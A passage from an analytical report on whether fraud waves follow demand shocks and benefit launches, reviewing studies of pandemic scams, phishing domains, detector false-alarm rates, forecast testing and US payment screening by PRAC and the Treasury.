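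Consumer scams also often came from people who were already running scams, such as the men in Vietnam who switched to selling sanitizer they didn't have. Program fraud drew in more newcomers, because making a false claim may take little more than filling out a form. Fraud seems to have come fastest where a government announced a payment and made it quickly, and slowest where the offender had to turn up in person, as a roofing contractor does.

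### Shocks without a wave

These five cases are well documented because fraud occurred. A shortage that passes without unusual fraud leads to no hearings or criminal charges, so a list of fraud waves is poor evidence of how often shocks lead to fraud waves. The list would look the same whether the five waves came from five shocks or 100.

The 1918–19 influenza pandemic was a very large shock, but it left almost no record of fraud. *Fraud and pandemics* (Levi and Smith, 2022) reports that the main books and articles on the pandemic mention fraud only as a metaphor. Levi and Smith found a Seattle funeral director accused of burying sailors in cheaper caskets than the government had paid for, but a court acquitted him after a retrial. Companies also sold remedies that didn't work, at a time when the law tolerated many deceptive health claims.

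This doesn't show that fraud was rare in 1918, because historians may not have looked for it. But governments offered far less aid then, and Levi and Smith argue that large aid programs were one reason COVID-19 created many more opportunities for fraud than earlier pandemics.

### Complaints and local jobs

A better test starts with changes in the economy and then checks whether fraud followed. In *The Cyclicality of Fraud*, FTC economists Raval and Rosenbaum did this with ten sets of US complaint data, the oldest beginning in 2001. They tested whether complaints in a metropolitan area or state rose or fell when local employment changed.

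Their datasets include Consumer Sentinel as a whole and four of its parts, along with complaints to the FBI and a money transfer company. The ten therefore overlap, and provide less independent evidence than the number suggests. Leaving out some detail, the model for each dataset is:

expected complaints = exp(β × log employment + c × log population + area effect + year effect)

The area effect accounts for places where people always file more complaints, and the year effect removes nationwide changes, such as the FBI joining Sentinel in 2020. The coefficient β is the elasticity of complaints with respect to local employment.

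Raval and Rosenbaum pool all ten datasets and estimate that a 10% rise in a metropolitan area's employment goes with 1.6% fewer complaints, an elasticity of −0.16. When they let each area follow its own long-term trend, the same rise goes with 1.9% more complaints, an elasticity of 0.19. Neither estimate is statistically different from zero. The corresponding state elasticities are −0.51 and 0.23, and only the first differs significantly from zero. None of the four estimates supports a strong link between fraud and the local economy.

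Individual kinds of complaint vary much more. The last column applies each metropolitan estimate to a 5% fall in local employment, and the 95% ranges come from the published standard errors:

| Complaints about | Elasticity | 95% range | Change if employment falls 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investments | 2.76 | 1.9 to 3.6 | −13% |
| Money transfers (Sentinel) | 2.31 | 1.8 to 2.8 | −11% |
| Online shopping | 0.40 | −0.1 to 0.9 | −2% |
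| Imposters | 0.12 | −0.4 to 0.6 | −1% |
| Identity theft | −1.84 | −2.5 to −1.2 | +10% |
| Debt collection | −5.55 | −7.3 to −3.8 | +33% |

Investment complaints rise when the economy is strong and people have more money to invest. Debt collection complaints rise in downturns, but many may be about harsh treatment by real collectors, so they are a poor measure of fraud.

The result for identity theft is the most relevant. Raval and Rosenbaum explain the negative elasticity by pointing out that governments pay out more in unemployment benefits and stimulus payments when people lose their jobs, so a stolen identity is worth more in a downturn.

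The estimate fits that explanation but doesn't test it directly, because the model includes employment but not benefit payments. Much of the result could also come from the pandemic, when reports of benefit-related identity theft soared. The year effects remove the nationwide increase, but if the places that lost the most jobs also had the most false claims, 2020 and 2021 could still account for much of the result. Raval and Rosenbaum don't give an estimate without those years.

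The method assumes that people's readiness to complain doesn't change with the local economy. Raval and Rosenbaum acknowledge that it might, since people who lose their jobs may have more time to complain and more need to recover the money. Complaints would then rise in bad years even if fraud didn't, biasing every elasticity downward. In that case, investment scams would follow the economy even more closely than the table shows, and the estimate for identity theft would be exaggerated.

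A general increase in complaining probably doesn't explain the whole identity theft result, because complaints about imposters and online shopping should then also have risen in bad years. But layoffs could increase reports of identity theft without increasing the theft itself, because more people apply for benefits and some discover the theft only when they apply.

The near-zero overall result doesn't rule out an effect of demand shocks. Local employment doesn't measure how many people want masks, and the year effects remove much of any shock that hits the whole country at once. Annual totals would also make a six-week wave hard to see. The result is better evidence against the idea that hard times raise all fraud. Particular kinds of fraud seem to rise when there is more of the money they target, whether that is savings in a boom or benefits in a slump.

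Raval and Rosenbaum also looked at employment where offenders were located. In the Sentinel data on money transfers, a 5% fall in employment where the recipient collected the money was associated with about 25% more complaints. This is what Becker's model predicts when the legal wage falls. But separate data from one money transfer company, covering 2004 to 2014, show no clear effect.

### British announcements and phishing texts

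The best evidence on timing comes from Britain, where the government announced one kind of help after another in spring 2020. In *Cyber Security in the Age of COVID-19*, Lallie, Shepherd and colleagues (2020) used four search engines to find reports of pandemic-related attacks, then compared the British ones with government announcements. All 17 British attacks they analyzed used phishing emails or text messages. Sixteen aimed at financial fraud and one at extortion.

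Several of the attacks closely matched an announcement:

| Announcement | Date | Scam | Date of scam | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial help in the budget | March 11 | Text offering a relief payment | March 20 | 9 days |
| Vouchers to replace free school meals | March 19 | Text asking parents for bank details | March 24 | 5 days |
| Lockdown, with fines | March 23 | Text about a fine for breaking the rules | March 25 or 27 | 2 or 4 days |
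| Help with council tax | March 24 | Offer of a tax rebate | May 15 | 52 days |
| Job retention scheme | April 17 | Email offering a payment | April 19 | 2 days |

The lockdown scam has two dates because the paper gives March 25 in its text and March 27 in its table. The delay for the job retention scheme depends on which announcement is counted. The scam appeared 30 days after the government first announced the scheme on March 20, and one day before the scheme opened for claims on April 20. When an article gave no date for an attack, Lallie and colleagues used the article's date, so some scams may have started earlier than listed.

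Short delays are weak evidence here because there were so many announcements. Every day from March 11 to April 2 was within nine days after at least one announcement in the table, so a scam unrelated to any of them could easily have seemed to follow one. The content of the messages is more convincing, because a scammer is unlikely to have thought of free school meals by chance five days after the government announced vouchers for them.

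Other scams matched no announcement, including a "goodwill" payment of £250 and several offers of supermarket vouchers. Tax rebate scams were circulating before the budget, when a rebate was only under discussion. Lallie and colleagues call the overall link a "loose correlation" and say more work is needed to find out whether it could support a predictive model. Their timeline doesn't show how many people received each message or lost money, so even a perfect match would be evidence about which themes scammers chose, not how much fraud occurred.

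### Tax season and the start of the school year

Some rises in demand come at the same time every year. *The Anatomy of Scam Scenarios* analyzed 102,054 reports made to the Better Business Bureau's Scam Tracker between February 2024 and October 2025. Reports of scammers posing as the US Internal Revenue Service rose sharply from January to April 2025 and peaked around the filing deadline. Reports of student loan scams rose from July to September 2025, around the start of the school year.

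The tax result is plausible, because people expect to hear from the tax agency in spring and may worry about owing money. The student loan result is harder to interpret, because Congress overhauled federal student loans in July 2025, which could have caused the same rise in any season. The analysis covers only the 2025 peaks, although its data also include the summer of 2024 and most of that year's tax season. A second peak at the same time of year would be much better evidence of a seasonal pattern.

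The researchers also hand-picked these two examples, which they found by searching the reports for keywords. They don't report how many of their 18 scam types are seasonal. The dataset can't be used to study a repeat of the mask shortage either, because the researchers removed reports of undelivered online purchases.

### Toll texts and investment scams

In January 2025, people across the United States received a flood of scam texts about unpaid road tolls. No demand shock preceded them, and at least one recipient didn't own a car. According to Krebs on Security (2025), the surge coincided with new features in phishing kits, which are ready-made packages for running such scams. A Chinese service called Lighthouse offered a page imitating the Massachusetts toll system on January 10 and one for North Texas on January 14.

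Toll scams existed before the new kits. The FBI had received more than 2,000 complaints about them by April 2024, according to DomainTools' *You Must Pay the Toll Troll* (2024), and unpaid tolls rank fourth in the FTC's *Top text scams of 2024* (2025). The kits probably helped the fraud spread, which in the entry model makes this a wave caused by a lower entry cost rather than a higher gain. Krebs on Security had connected an earlier surge, of texts about US Postal Service parcels in October 2023, to another new kit, and monitoring shortages would not have predicted either wave.

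A researcher at the security company SecAlliance told Krebs on Security that the groups were moving from parcels to tolls because everyone was tired of the parcel texts. Scammers may therefore change themes because the old one has become less effective, even if nothing has made the new one more attractive.

Toll texts seem to have caused modest losses. Reports of government imposters rose 40% in 2025, partly because of these texts, but reported losses to such imposters rose only 17%, from $789 million to about $920 million, according to FTC figures. The average loss per report therefore fell by about 17%, although new data from toll agencies may have affected that figure.

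Investment scams are a much more expensive counterexample, accounting for about half of the fraud losses consumers reported in 2025. The FBI's complaint center, IC3, counted $8.6 billion in losses to investment fraud that year, compared with $503 million to nonpayment and nondelivery, the category that would include masks that never arrive.

Investment scams depend on demand in the broad sense that people must want to invest. Levi and Smith suggest that low interest rates and household savings built up during the pandemic made high returns more tempting. But this demand builds gradually and never entirely goes away, so there is no shock to serve as a warning.

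Some of the costliest imposter scams begin with a fake bank security alert, which can arrive at any time of year. Consumer fraud other than investment and imposter scams accounts for only about $4.5 billion of the $15.9 billion in reported losses. Even perfect forecasts of scams about scarce goods would therefore cover a fairly small part of reported consumer losses. By contrast, one set of shocks in 2020 led to program fraud losses several times larger than all the losses consumers reported in 2025.

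### New fraud or a new theme

A fraud wave on one theme doesn't necessarily mean total fraud has grown. Suppose a group sends 1,000 fake parcel texts a day. If it replaces 600 of them with fake toll texts, toll scams rise from zero to 600 a day, but the total stays at 1,000. If it adds the 600 toll texts instead, toll scams rise by the same amount, but the total grows to 1,600.

In the week after the World Health Organization named COVID-19 on February 11, 2020, Microsoft saw an elevenfold increase in attacks that used the disease as bait. These still made up less than 2% of the attacks it saw each month, and total malware detections worldwide barely changed. Microsoft concluded that known attackers were reusing their existing tools with new bait, and that the pandemic attacks replaced other attacks. Its data cover malicious messages and software, so they don't include people who paid a fake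 shop for masks.

Cryptocurrency scammers also exploited the pandemic. *Don't Fish in Troubled Waters! Characterizing Coronavirus-themed Cryptocurrency Scams* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2020) documents 195 such scams, including Ponzi schemes, fake donations and other familiar types with a pandemic label. The 6,329 victims it identified lost at least $330,000, or about $52 each. One blackmailer had earned only six cents by threatening to infect people with the virus unless they paid in bitcoin.

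Fraud can also grow while its theme stays the same. Bitaab, Cho and colleagues (2021), in *Scam Pandemic*, worked with a large financial company that could detect when people fell for phishing sites imitating it. There were 2.2 times as many victims in March 2020 as in February, but only 0.51% of the phishing sites mentioned the pandemic. The number of sites hardly rose, so the average site must have had more victims. Bitaab and colleagues think attackers sent more messages when more people were online. Counting only scams that mentioned the virus would have missed most of this growth.

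To tell whether a shock increased fraud or only changed its theme, researchers have to compare total fraud with the amount they would have expected without the shock. *Fraud, Pandemics and Economic Crises since 1850*, a University of Lausanne research project description, calls the difference "excess frauds", by analogy with excess deaths. Total deaths can rise by less than the number of people an epidemic kills, because some of them would have died of something else.

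British data allow a rough version of this test. The N8 Policing Research Partnership's *Hands, face, cyber space* reports that online shopping fraud surged in spring 2020, but that total fraud reported to Action Fraud rose clearly above its forecast only in June and July, then moved back toward it in August. This suggests that much of the surge replaced other fraud, such as ticket fraud, and that total fraud grew for about two months. Reporting delays could have shifted some of these dates.

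The $100 billion in false claims on pandemic benefit programs almost certainly added to total fraud, because no existing fraud was large enough to have shrunk by that much. Minnesota's housing program also gave fraudsters a new source of money, although some of them may have dropped other schemes to pursue it. It is much less clear how much scams about weight-loss drugs or hurricanes added to the total. In general, new public money seems more likely to create additional fraud, while a shortage of goods may often give existing scammers a more convincing story.

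AI could also make it more common for groups running consumer scams to add new scams without dropping old ones. A group with only enough workers for one scam has to drop parcel scams to start toll scams, but it may be able to run both if a chatbot handles the conversations cheaply. Existing groups may already run several scams at once to some extent. *The Anatomy of Scam Scenarios* found a cluster of 3,809 reports, covering all 18 types of scam, linked by shared web addresses, phone numbers or other details. But unrelated scammers can use the same web hosting company, so the cluster may contain many separate groups, and the analysis doesn't establish whether any of them used AI to run several scams at once.

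## Whether forecasts could be accurate enough to act on

It is easy to predict that some fraud will follow a demand shock. That prediction will often be correct after a hurricane or the launch of a generous benefit, but a bank or regulator can't use it to decide what to do differently. A forecast of which theme will surge, and in which weeks, would be harder to make but more useful, because an agency could time its warnings to match. Identifying particular fraudulent websites, accounts or claims before they take any money is harder still.

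Most of the research is about picking out websites, because they leave public records. Much less of it deals with forecasting themes.

### Signs that come before the losses

Some warning signs appear before anyone loses money. Others appear only after the fraud has begun, but they can still help if the wave is long.

| Warning sign | Lead time | Leads or records |
|---|---|---|
| Date a law or benefit takes effect | Days to months | Leads false claims |
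| Storm forecast | Days for donation scams, months for contractor fraud | Leads |
| Drug shortage list | Unknown | Records a shortage, not fraud |
| Search interest | Unknown | Records demand |
| New domain names on the theme | Hours to weeks | Leads some losses |
| Early complaints | None for the first victims, weeks for later ones | Records fraud, but can lead the rest of the wave |

Opening dates are the best of these signs for program fraud, because the government publishes them before anyone can file a claim. They are less useful for consumer scams, which can start before a program opens, as the British job retention email scam did.

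A storm forecast gives defenders a few days' notice of fake charities. Contractor fraud can come more than a year after the storm, so defenders could wait to see which houses were damaged.

The drug shortage list predicted the end of Ozempic fraud poorly, and without counts from 2022 it's impossible to say whether it predicted the start.

Data on search interest is free and up to date, and it roughly measures how many people might see a fake ad, but it may not give earlier warning than other signs. *Registrations Related to COVID-19* (Lloyd, 2021), a report for ICANN, which coordinates the internet's domain names, tracked new domain names containing "vaccine". Registrations began to rise in November 2020 and peaked in mid-January 2021, and Google searches showed a similar pattern. Lloyd didn't compare either series with fraud losses.

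### Counting pandemic websites

Before opening a fake shop at its own web address, a fraudster has to register a domain name, such as example.com, and researchers can see most new registrations within days. Kawaoka, Chiba and colleagues (2021), in *A First Look at COVID-19 Domain Names*, found 166,825 new names containing "covid" or "corona" from late December 2019 to September 2020. Registrations peaked around March 2020, about a month before that spring's peak in infections.

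That month's notice was of infections rather than fraud. Bitaab and colleagues found that registrations of pandemic-related domain names jumped in early March, from an average of 155 a day before then to 7,453 a day in March and April. The number of phishing victims surged two or three weeks later, in late March. But hardly any of the phishing sites mentioned the pandemic, so the new names can't explain most of that surge.

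The share of these names judged malicious depends heavily on the test. Kawaoka's team checked 10,000 active sites with VirusTotal, a service that combines the verdicts of dozens of security scanners. At least one scanner flagged 6,362 sites. One particular scanner flagged 6,256 of those, possibly just because their names contained "covid" or "corona". Only 357 sites (3.6%) had flags from two or more scanners.

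ICANN's own monitoring produced similarly low figures. Lloyd looked for reports of phishing or malware on 210,939 names and found at least one report for 6.1%, but strong evidence for only 1.8%. By May 2022, ICANN (2022) had extended the project to the war in Ukraine and examined 438,819 names using 579 search terms. It considered 23,452 of them potentially active and malicious.

| Study | Names or sites checked | Test | Share that met it |
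|---|---|---|---|
| Xia and colleagues | 175,966 pandemic names | One scanner | 57% |
| Kawaoka and colleagues | 10,000 active pandemic sites | One scanner | 64% |
| Kawaoka and colleagues | The same 10,000 sites | Two scanners | 3.6% |
| Lloyd | 210,939 pandemic names | One report | 6.1% |
| Lloyd | The same 210,939 names | Strong evidence | 1.8% |
| ICANN | 438,819 names | Potentially active and malicious | 5.3% |
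| Bitaab and colleagues | 467,323 pandemic names | On a phishing blocklist | 0.2% |
| Mia and colleagues | 2,118 live Ukraine sites | One risk-scoring service | 24% |

None of these figures measures fake shops well. Lloyd's project covered only phishing and malware, so it didn't check whether the masks offered on a site existed. The 210,939 names also date from May 2020 or later, after registrations had peaked at 5,543 on April 4.

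Bitaab and colleagues concluded that many of the domain names in their data belonged to other kinds of scams, partly because only 774 of them were on a list of known legitimate sites. But more than 99% of the names were on neither that list nor a phishing blocklist, and a site's absence from a list of legitimate sites is poor evidence that it is a scam. In a study by Kawaoka's team, three people classified 1,000 sites with real content and put 405 in a health category that included hospitals and testing.

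The 24% for Ukraine is also hard to interpret. Mia and colleagues started with 18,321 names from the first five months of the war, but analyzed only the sites still live about two years later, which would exclude a scam site that disappeared within a week. They also sorted the sites into three groups by features such as page size, and the service flagged 68% of the sites in the worst group. They then examined 50 sites from that group by hand and found 38 suspicious, but classed only 11 as scams.

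Detectors have even less information early in an event. Mia and colleagues treat the first seven to ten days as the early stage, when nobody has yet labeled sites as good or bad. Even long afterward, VirusTotal had no record of two-thirds of the Ukraine sites.

A new domain name that refers to a crisis may not be much more suspicious than any other new domain name. Interisle (2026), a consulting group, found that security companies had blocklisted 10% of the 85 million generic domain names created in 2025, and projected that criminals had registered closer to 20%. These blocklists include scam sites, so the figures aren't directly comparable with ICANN's. The ending of a name seems more informative than its theme. Interisle counted 4.9% of new .com names as malicious, compared with 72.9% of new .locker names.

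Choosing which words to search for is another problem. One of ICANN's keyword searches matched 662,111 names, but Lloyd thought only about 170,000 of them concerned the pandemic, according to cctld.ru, the site of the body that manages Russia's domain. Defenders also can't search for what people will want next unless they know what it is. ICANN had to keep adding words as public attention shifted, such as "passport" and "ivermectin" (both examples are from its January 2022 project summary).

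Even in hindsight, it can be hard to say when a theme peaked. *Data-Driven Characterization and Detection of COVID-19 Themed Malicious Websites* (2021) reports that malicious pandemic sites peaked at 3,981 on March 20, 2020, in one data source and at 18,495 on March 25 in another. Whether a forecast of the peak was right could therefore depend on which source is used to check it.

### Why most alarms can be false

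Suppose a shock leads to 1,000 new domain names, 50 of them malicious, and a detector catches 90% of the malicious names but wrongly flags 5% of the rest. The detector would raise 45 correct alarms and about 48 false ones (5% of 950), so slightly more than half of its alarms would be false.

If only 10 of the 1,000 names are malicious, the same detector produces 9 correct alarms and about 50 false ones. Now 85% of the alarms are false, although the detector hasn't become any worse. In general, if b is the malicious share, s the share of malicious names that the detector catches and f the share of harmless names that it wrongly flags, then

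share of alarms that are correct = bs / [bs + (1 − b)f]

When malicious names are rare, reducing f usually helps more than increasing s. *PREDATOR*, a system that judges names at the moment of registration, caught 70% of malicious names in a test on .com and .net and wrongly flagged only 0.35% of the others. For 1,000 names, the two sets of error rates give:

| Malicious share | Example detector: correct / false alarms | Share correct | PREDATOR's rates: correct / false alarms | Share correct |
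|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 45 / 48 | 49% | 35 / 3 | 91% |
| 1.8% | 16 / 49 | 25% | 13 / 3 | 79% |
| 1% | 9 / 50 | 15% | 7 / 3 | 67% |

PREDATOR's rates look much better, even though it would miss 15 of the 50 malicious names in the first row and the example detector would miss only five. But its false alarm rate might rise after a shock, because PREDATOR looks for bursts of registrations and similar names, and a pandemic also leads honest people to register similar names in a burst.

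Lloyd describes a false alarm that probably arose this way. On February 19 and 20, 2021, about 110 new domain names a day began with "myvaccine" followed by a US state or its abbreviation. A security provider flagged them, probably because of the pattern, but Lloyd found only parked pages, which are placeholders with no real content.

Some detectors rely less on the wording of the domain name. *MANTIS* (2025) looks for malicious domains on hosting services with a poor reputation, and 98.8% of its alarms were correct after an expert checked the doubtful ones. Such a system can work without data on mask shortages. Forecasting demand may therefore add little to the search for individual sites, even if it helps a regulator choose what to warn about.

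Whether a detector is accurate enough depends on what a defender does with its alarms. Suppose that blocking a fake shop saves buyers $1,000, while blocking an honest site by mistake costs $200 (both figures are invented). Blocking then pays if more than one alarm in six is correct. The example detector easily meets that standard when 5% of names are malicious, but narrowly fails when 1% are. A lower standard is enough if an alarm only prompts someone to look at the site. A higher standard is needed if a mistake could do much more harm, such as blocking a hospital's page about COVID testing.

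The same arithmetic applies to forecasting the themes of fraud, but the base rate is unknown because nobody has counted how many shocks are not followed by a fraud wave.

### Days to prepare, hours to steal

A malicious domain often exists for weeks before anyone identifies it. Mashood and Nabeel's *A Longitudinal Study of Recently Observed Malicious Domains* (2026) covered 1.52 million malicious domains that VirusTotal first saw between January and May 2026. Among those that attackers seemed to have registered themselves, the median time from registration to detection was 60 days. About 30% were detected within a week, and 7% within a day. For phishing domains alone, *Registration, Detection, and Deregistration* (2025) found a median of 16.3 days.

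These gaps aren't all lead time, because a site may have been cheating people before it was detected. The active period can also be very short. Spamhaus' *Supporting researchers* (2025) reports a University College London study of more than 15,000 new phishing domains, in which 89% were active for less than two days. *DarkDNS* (2024) cites a 2020 finding that the average phishing campaign lasted 21 hours from start to last victim.

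A defender who waits for the first victim's report may therefore have only a few hours left to act. Judging domain names when they are registered could give much more time, particularly as some criminals leave names unused for months to make them look less suspicious. Palo Alto Networks, which sells such a system, reports that the system found malicious names an average of 9.25 days before a public scanner did.

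Mashood and Nabeel found that 78% of the attackers' domain names were registered in batches of at least five, with the same registrar on the same day. The names often looked random, such as 10jfr.top, so watching for words such as "mask" would miss many of them. A crew with a stock of these names could put up a fake mask shop after the shock without registering a new one.

If AI let fraudsters prepare faster, defenders who watch for those preparations would get less notice. Suppose a crew registers a domain name on its first day of preparation, and a defender reviews new names once a week. If the crew needs four weeks to prepare, the defender sees the name at least three weeks before the first sale. If AI cuts preparation to two days, the fake shop opens before the next review about five times out of seven. Daily reviews would restore at least a day's notice, but only if the defender could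 recognize the site as a fake before it opened.

AI wouldn't change the timing of some other signs. A benefit would still open on the same date, although AI could help more fraudsters be ready that morning. Buyers would still wait weeks before complaining about missing parcels.

Detection times don't show whether criminals have already sped up. The 60-day median from 2026 is longer than the 16.3 days for phishing, but the studies covered different kinds of names and used different detection services.

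### What a fair test would look like

A test of theme forecasts would have to include cases in which nothing happened. It could work like this:

1. At the start of each month, list new shocks by a fixed rule, such as every drug that has joined the FDA's shortage list, every declared disaster and every benefit that is about to open.
2. Match each shock with a similar theme that has had none, such as a drug with comparable sales and steady supply.
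3. Before seeing any fraud data, define a wave and a deadline. For example, reports might have to reach twice their expected level for four weeks in a row, starting within 90 days.
4. Count the waves that the forecast predicted, the waves that it missed and the false alarms.
5. Compare the results with a forecast based only on each theme's past trend and the season.

The matched themes are needed because fraud rises for many reasons. If waves follow 12 of 40 shocks but also appear in 12 of the 40 matched themes, the shocks haven't helped predict them. The comparison with trend and season keeps predictable rises, such as tax scams in April, from counting as successful forecasts. Reports would have to come from the same organizations throughout, because a new contributor to Consumer Sentinel could increase the number of reports without any rise in fraud.

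No published study appears to have done this for consumer scams or program fraud. The closest work is on cyberattacks. The US intelligence research agency IARPA ran a forecasting program called CAUSE, in which a separate team updated the record of real attacks each month (IARPA, 2015), so forecasters couldn't choose the outcomes that suited them.

*DARKMENTION* (Almukaynizi, Marin and colleagues, 2018) describes a system in the program that learned rules linking hackers' discussions of software flaws to later attacks on two companies. It reports that the system's warnings came an average of three days before the attacks. A warning counted as correct only if it named the right type of attack and the right day. On F1, a measure that penalizes both misses and false alarms, the system beat simpler ones by an average of about 45% at one company and 57% at the other. The researchers did the scoring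 themselves, on three months of data from one company and four weeks from the other.

Two other CAUSE papers explicitly compared their forecasts with ones based on past attacks alone. *Discovering Signals from Web Sources to Predict Cyber Attacks* (2018) found that signals from the web improved on those forecasts. *Predicting Cyber Events by Leveraging Hacker Sentiment* (2018) used the same model with and without outside signals, and gave forecasts a fixed margin of 0.9 to 1.6 days, depending on the type of attack.

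These results may not carry over to the most harmful frauds. *Challenges in Forecasting Malicious Events from Incomplete Data* (2020) found that attempted attacks were much easier to predict than the rarer, more dangerous ones. The number of scam texts could similarly be easier to forecast than large losses.

A more recent study shows why cases without an attack are useful. Emeksiz, Khatiwala and colleagues (2026), in *A Case-Control Measurement Study of OSINT Source Effectiveness for Critical Infrastructure Defense*, compared public warning sources across 54 cyberattacks and 12 software flaws or security bulletins with no known attack. The main US database of software flaws had entries linked to 11 of the 54 attacks, but also to 11 of the 12 cases without one. Government cyber alerts covered 15 of the attacks, with a median lead time of 32 days, and none of the other cases. The attacks alone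 would have shown little difference between the two sources.

The study has weaknesses that a test on fraud should avoid. Emeksiz and colleagues included an attack only if some public signal had appeared by the day it happened, which leaves out attacks that came without warning. The coverage figures also include signals that appeared after the attack. With only 12 comparison cases, a source that raised no false alarms could still have an underlying false alarm rate as high as 22%. Bringing that limit below 5% would take about 60 comparison cases with no false alarms.

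Much of the data for a test on past shocks already exists, since shortage listings, disaster declarations and benefit launches all have official dates. The people who choose the shocks and define a wave would have to do so without looking at the fraud counts, which is difficult for anyone who already knows about the fraud in 2020.

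## What defenders can do before a wave arrives

A program can check claims before paying them whether or not anyone has forecast a fraud wave. The Pandemic Response Accountability Committee (PRAC), a group of federal inspectors general, estimated in its June 2025 *Fraud Prevention Alert* that three relief programs had paid about $79 billion to applicants with potentially stolen or invalid Social Security numbers. This is the most detailed estimate of what one simple check could have caught in 2020.

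### Checking Social Security numbers

PRAC drew a random sample of 662,000 identity records from 67.5 million funded applications for pandemic unemployment benefits, PPP loans and the Small Business Administration's disaster loans. It sent the Social Security numbers, names and any dates of birth to the Social Security Administration (SSA). Dieffenbach summarizes the request as three yes-or-no questions: whether the number was real, whether the name and date of birth matched it, and whether the person was alive. The SSA answered in less than a week without sharing its own records.

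In 23,854 cases (3.6%), the details didn't fully match:

| Problem | Records | Share of mismatches |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong name | 18,931 | 79% |
| Wrong date of birth | 2,783 | 12% |
| Number never issued | 2,130 | 9% |
| Other | 10 | under 0.1% |

Scaling up from the sample, PRAC estimated that applicants had used 1.4 to 1.5 million suspect numbers to obtain between $79.41 billion and $79.54 billion. The dollar range is too narrow. PRAC used a standard method, redrawing the checked records at random many times and measuring how much the total varied. But each redraw was the size of the full population, as if the SSA had checked tens of millions of records. With only 23,854 mismatches, the sampling error must be at least $1 billion in either direction.

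Even that is small compared with the uncertainty about how many mismatches were fraud. PRAC calls the payments "potentially" fraudulent because nicknames, misspellings and typing errors can also cause mismatches. It found some records that failed only because someone had swapped the first and last names. It can't estimate how common such errors were, partly because the SSA keeps its matching rules secret. If half of the name mismatches were innocent, and the innocent ones were spread evenly across the dollars paid, the $79 billion would fall to about $48 billion.

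The test also missed some fraud. PPP didn't require a date of birth, so 87% of the PPP records in the sample had none to check. Another 11,514 records matched perfectly but belonged to people who had died by the time the SSA replied. PRAC left these records out because some of the people may have been alive when they applied. It has since obtained their dates of death and is estimating how much money went to applicants who were already dead, according to its *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2026).

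The check would have helped least with unemployment benefits, where the losses were largest. They account for only $9.8 billion of the $79 billion, and that $9.8 billion is just 7–10% of what GAO estimates unemployment programs lost to fraud. A thief who has a victim's correct name, number and date of birth passes the check, as does someone who applies under their own name but lies about losing work.

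### The Fraud Prevention Engine

PRAC has also built the Fraud Prevention Engine, which looks for more than false identities. PRAC trained it on about 5 million applications for pandemic disaster loans. It can review about 20,000 applications a second, fast enough to process the first 8 million PUA applications in under seven minutes.

According to Dieffenbach, the Engine has three components:

- Unsupervised machine learning picks out applications that are unusual compared with the rest, without needing examples of fraud.
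- Supervised machine learning finds applications that resemble known pandemic frauds.
- Fixed rules flag specific faults, such as an invalid Social Security number.

The Engine gives each application a risk score, and PRAC then reports one of three outcomes to the agency: no issues, irregularities such as an invalid identifier, or significant signs of a fraud scheme. In the third case, PRAC and the agency's inspector general decide whether to investigate.

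PRAC estimates that the Engine would have flagged tens of billions of dollars in payments if it had existed in March 2020. This is weak evidence of its accuracy, since a tool that flagged every application would have flagged even more. PRAC hasn't given a false-alarm rate in its public descriptions of the Engine. If the tool wrongly flagged 1% of 8 million honest applications, 80,000 people would have to wait for a review.

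The 2020 scenario is also unrealistic because PRAC trained the Engine on applications from the pandemic. On its first day, a new program has no known frauds to learn from. The fixed rules should still work, and the search for unusual applications might, but the supervised models would have to rely on similarities to fraud in older programs. These models also learn only from frauds that someone caught, which may not be typical. In the Minnesota housing program, providers billed for real people, so looking for fake identities would have been little help.

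Sterling Thomas, GAO's chief scientist, told Congress that flawed data would produce poor results and that deploying AI hastily had already caused unintended consequences, Federal News Network reports.

In spring 2026, PRAC still described the Engine as a pilot that agencies would use for a second round of screening before payment. PRAC has promised to publish statistics on the results. In August, it joined the Justice Department's new National Fraud Detection Center, but PRAC (2026) mentions only PRAC's data and analysis, not the Engine.

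The National Fraud Detection Center probably won't do much to stop a first wave of false claims. It is a prosecutor-led team with analysts from many agencies, and its main task is to find leads for criminal cases, according to SBA OIG's *Department of Justice Announces Launch of National Fraud Detection Center* (2026). Combining data could still limit repeat offenses. In one pandemic scheme that PRAC identified, 100 applicants filed 450 applications across 24 states and obtained $2.6 million.

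### Screening federal payments

The Treasury Department already checks payments on a very large scale. Its Do Not Pay service lets agencies look up death records, invalid bank accounts and organizations that aren't eligible for federal money. Agencies must use the service to review payments, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Centralizing Access to Data to Prevent Improper Payments*. But in fiscal year 2024, only 4% of federal programs had completed the legal steps needed to use all of the service's databases, according to the Treasury's testimony to Congress in *Statement of Renata Miskell* (Miskell, 2026).

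By the end of September 2026, 99% of federal programs had access to Do Not Pay, according to *Treasury Expands Do Not Pay to 99% of Federal Programs* (2026). The number of records screened rose from 641 million to 2.3 billion in a year, though programs with access may not check every claim.

The Treasury also screened about $3.7 trillion in outgoing payments during fiscal year 2026. It sent roughly 13,500 of them, worth $175 million, back to the agencies that had requested them because the payees were dead. Those payments made up less than $1 of every $20,000 screened. Federal agencies estimated that they made $185.8 billion in improper payments in fiscal year 2025, according to GAO's *Improper Payments*. Many improper payments are mistakes rather than fraud, and most evidently go to living people.

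A newer check could help more in a fraud wave. On September 30, 2026, the Treasury began full use of a system that can confirm whether a bank account belongs to the intended recipient of a payment. The system could stop a thief who has all of a victim's details from sending the payment to his own account, but it wouldn't stop someone who opened an account in the victim's name or a business owner who invented employees.

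Even a perfect screen at the Treasury would have missed much of the fraud in 2020, because states paid the unemployment claims and private lenders made the PPP loans. The states and lenders would have had to run the checks themselves. States can use Do Not Pay, and the Treasury also supports a system that compares benefit records between states. In fiscal year 2025, that system identified about $1.3 billion in improper payments to people collecting benefits in more than one state.

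Checking eligibility requires other kinds of data, especially on income. When PRAC compared PPP applications with records of low-income housing benefits, it found over 40,000 people who had reported much higher incomes to the PPP than to the housing programs. Their loans came to more than $860 million. Some may have lied to one program or the other, and some may have been victims of identity theft.

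Miskell asked Congress to let the Treasury ask the tax agency yes-or-no questions, such as whether someone's income in a given year was below a certain amount. PRAC's test used the same principle, with the SSA confirming or rejecting details without disclosing its own. The House has since taken up H.R. 8463, a bill that would require fraud checks across the government before payment, according to the Congressional Record.

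### Honest applicants and displaced fraud

Every check also flags some honest people. A name mismatch is especially likely for someone who has recently married or whose surname has a hyphen. A person who has just lost a job may not be able to wait three weeks while an official sorts it out, and some people will give up.

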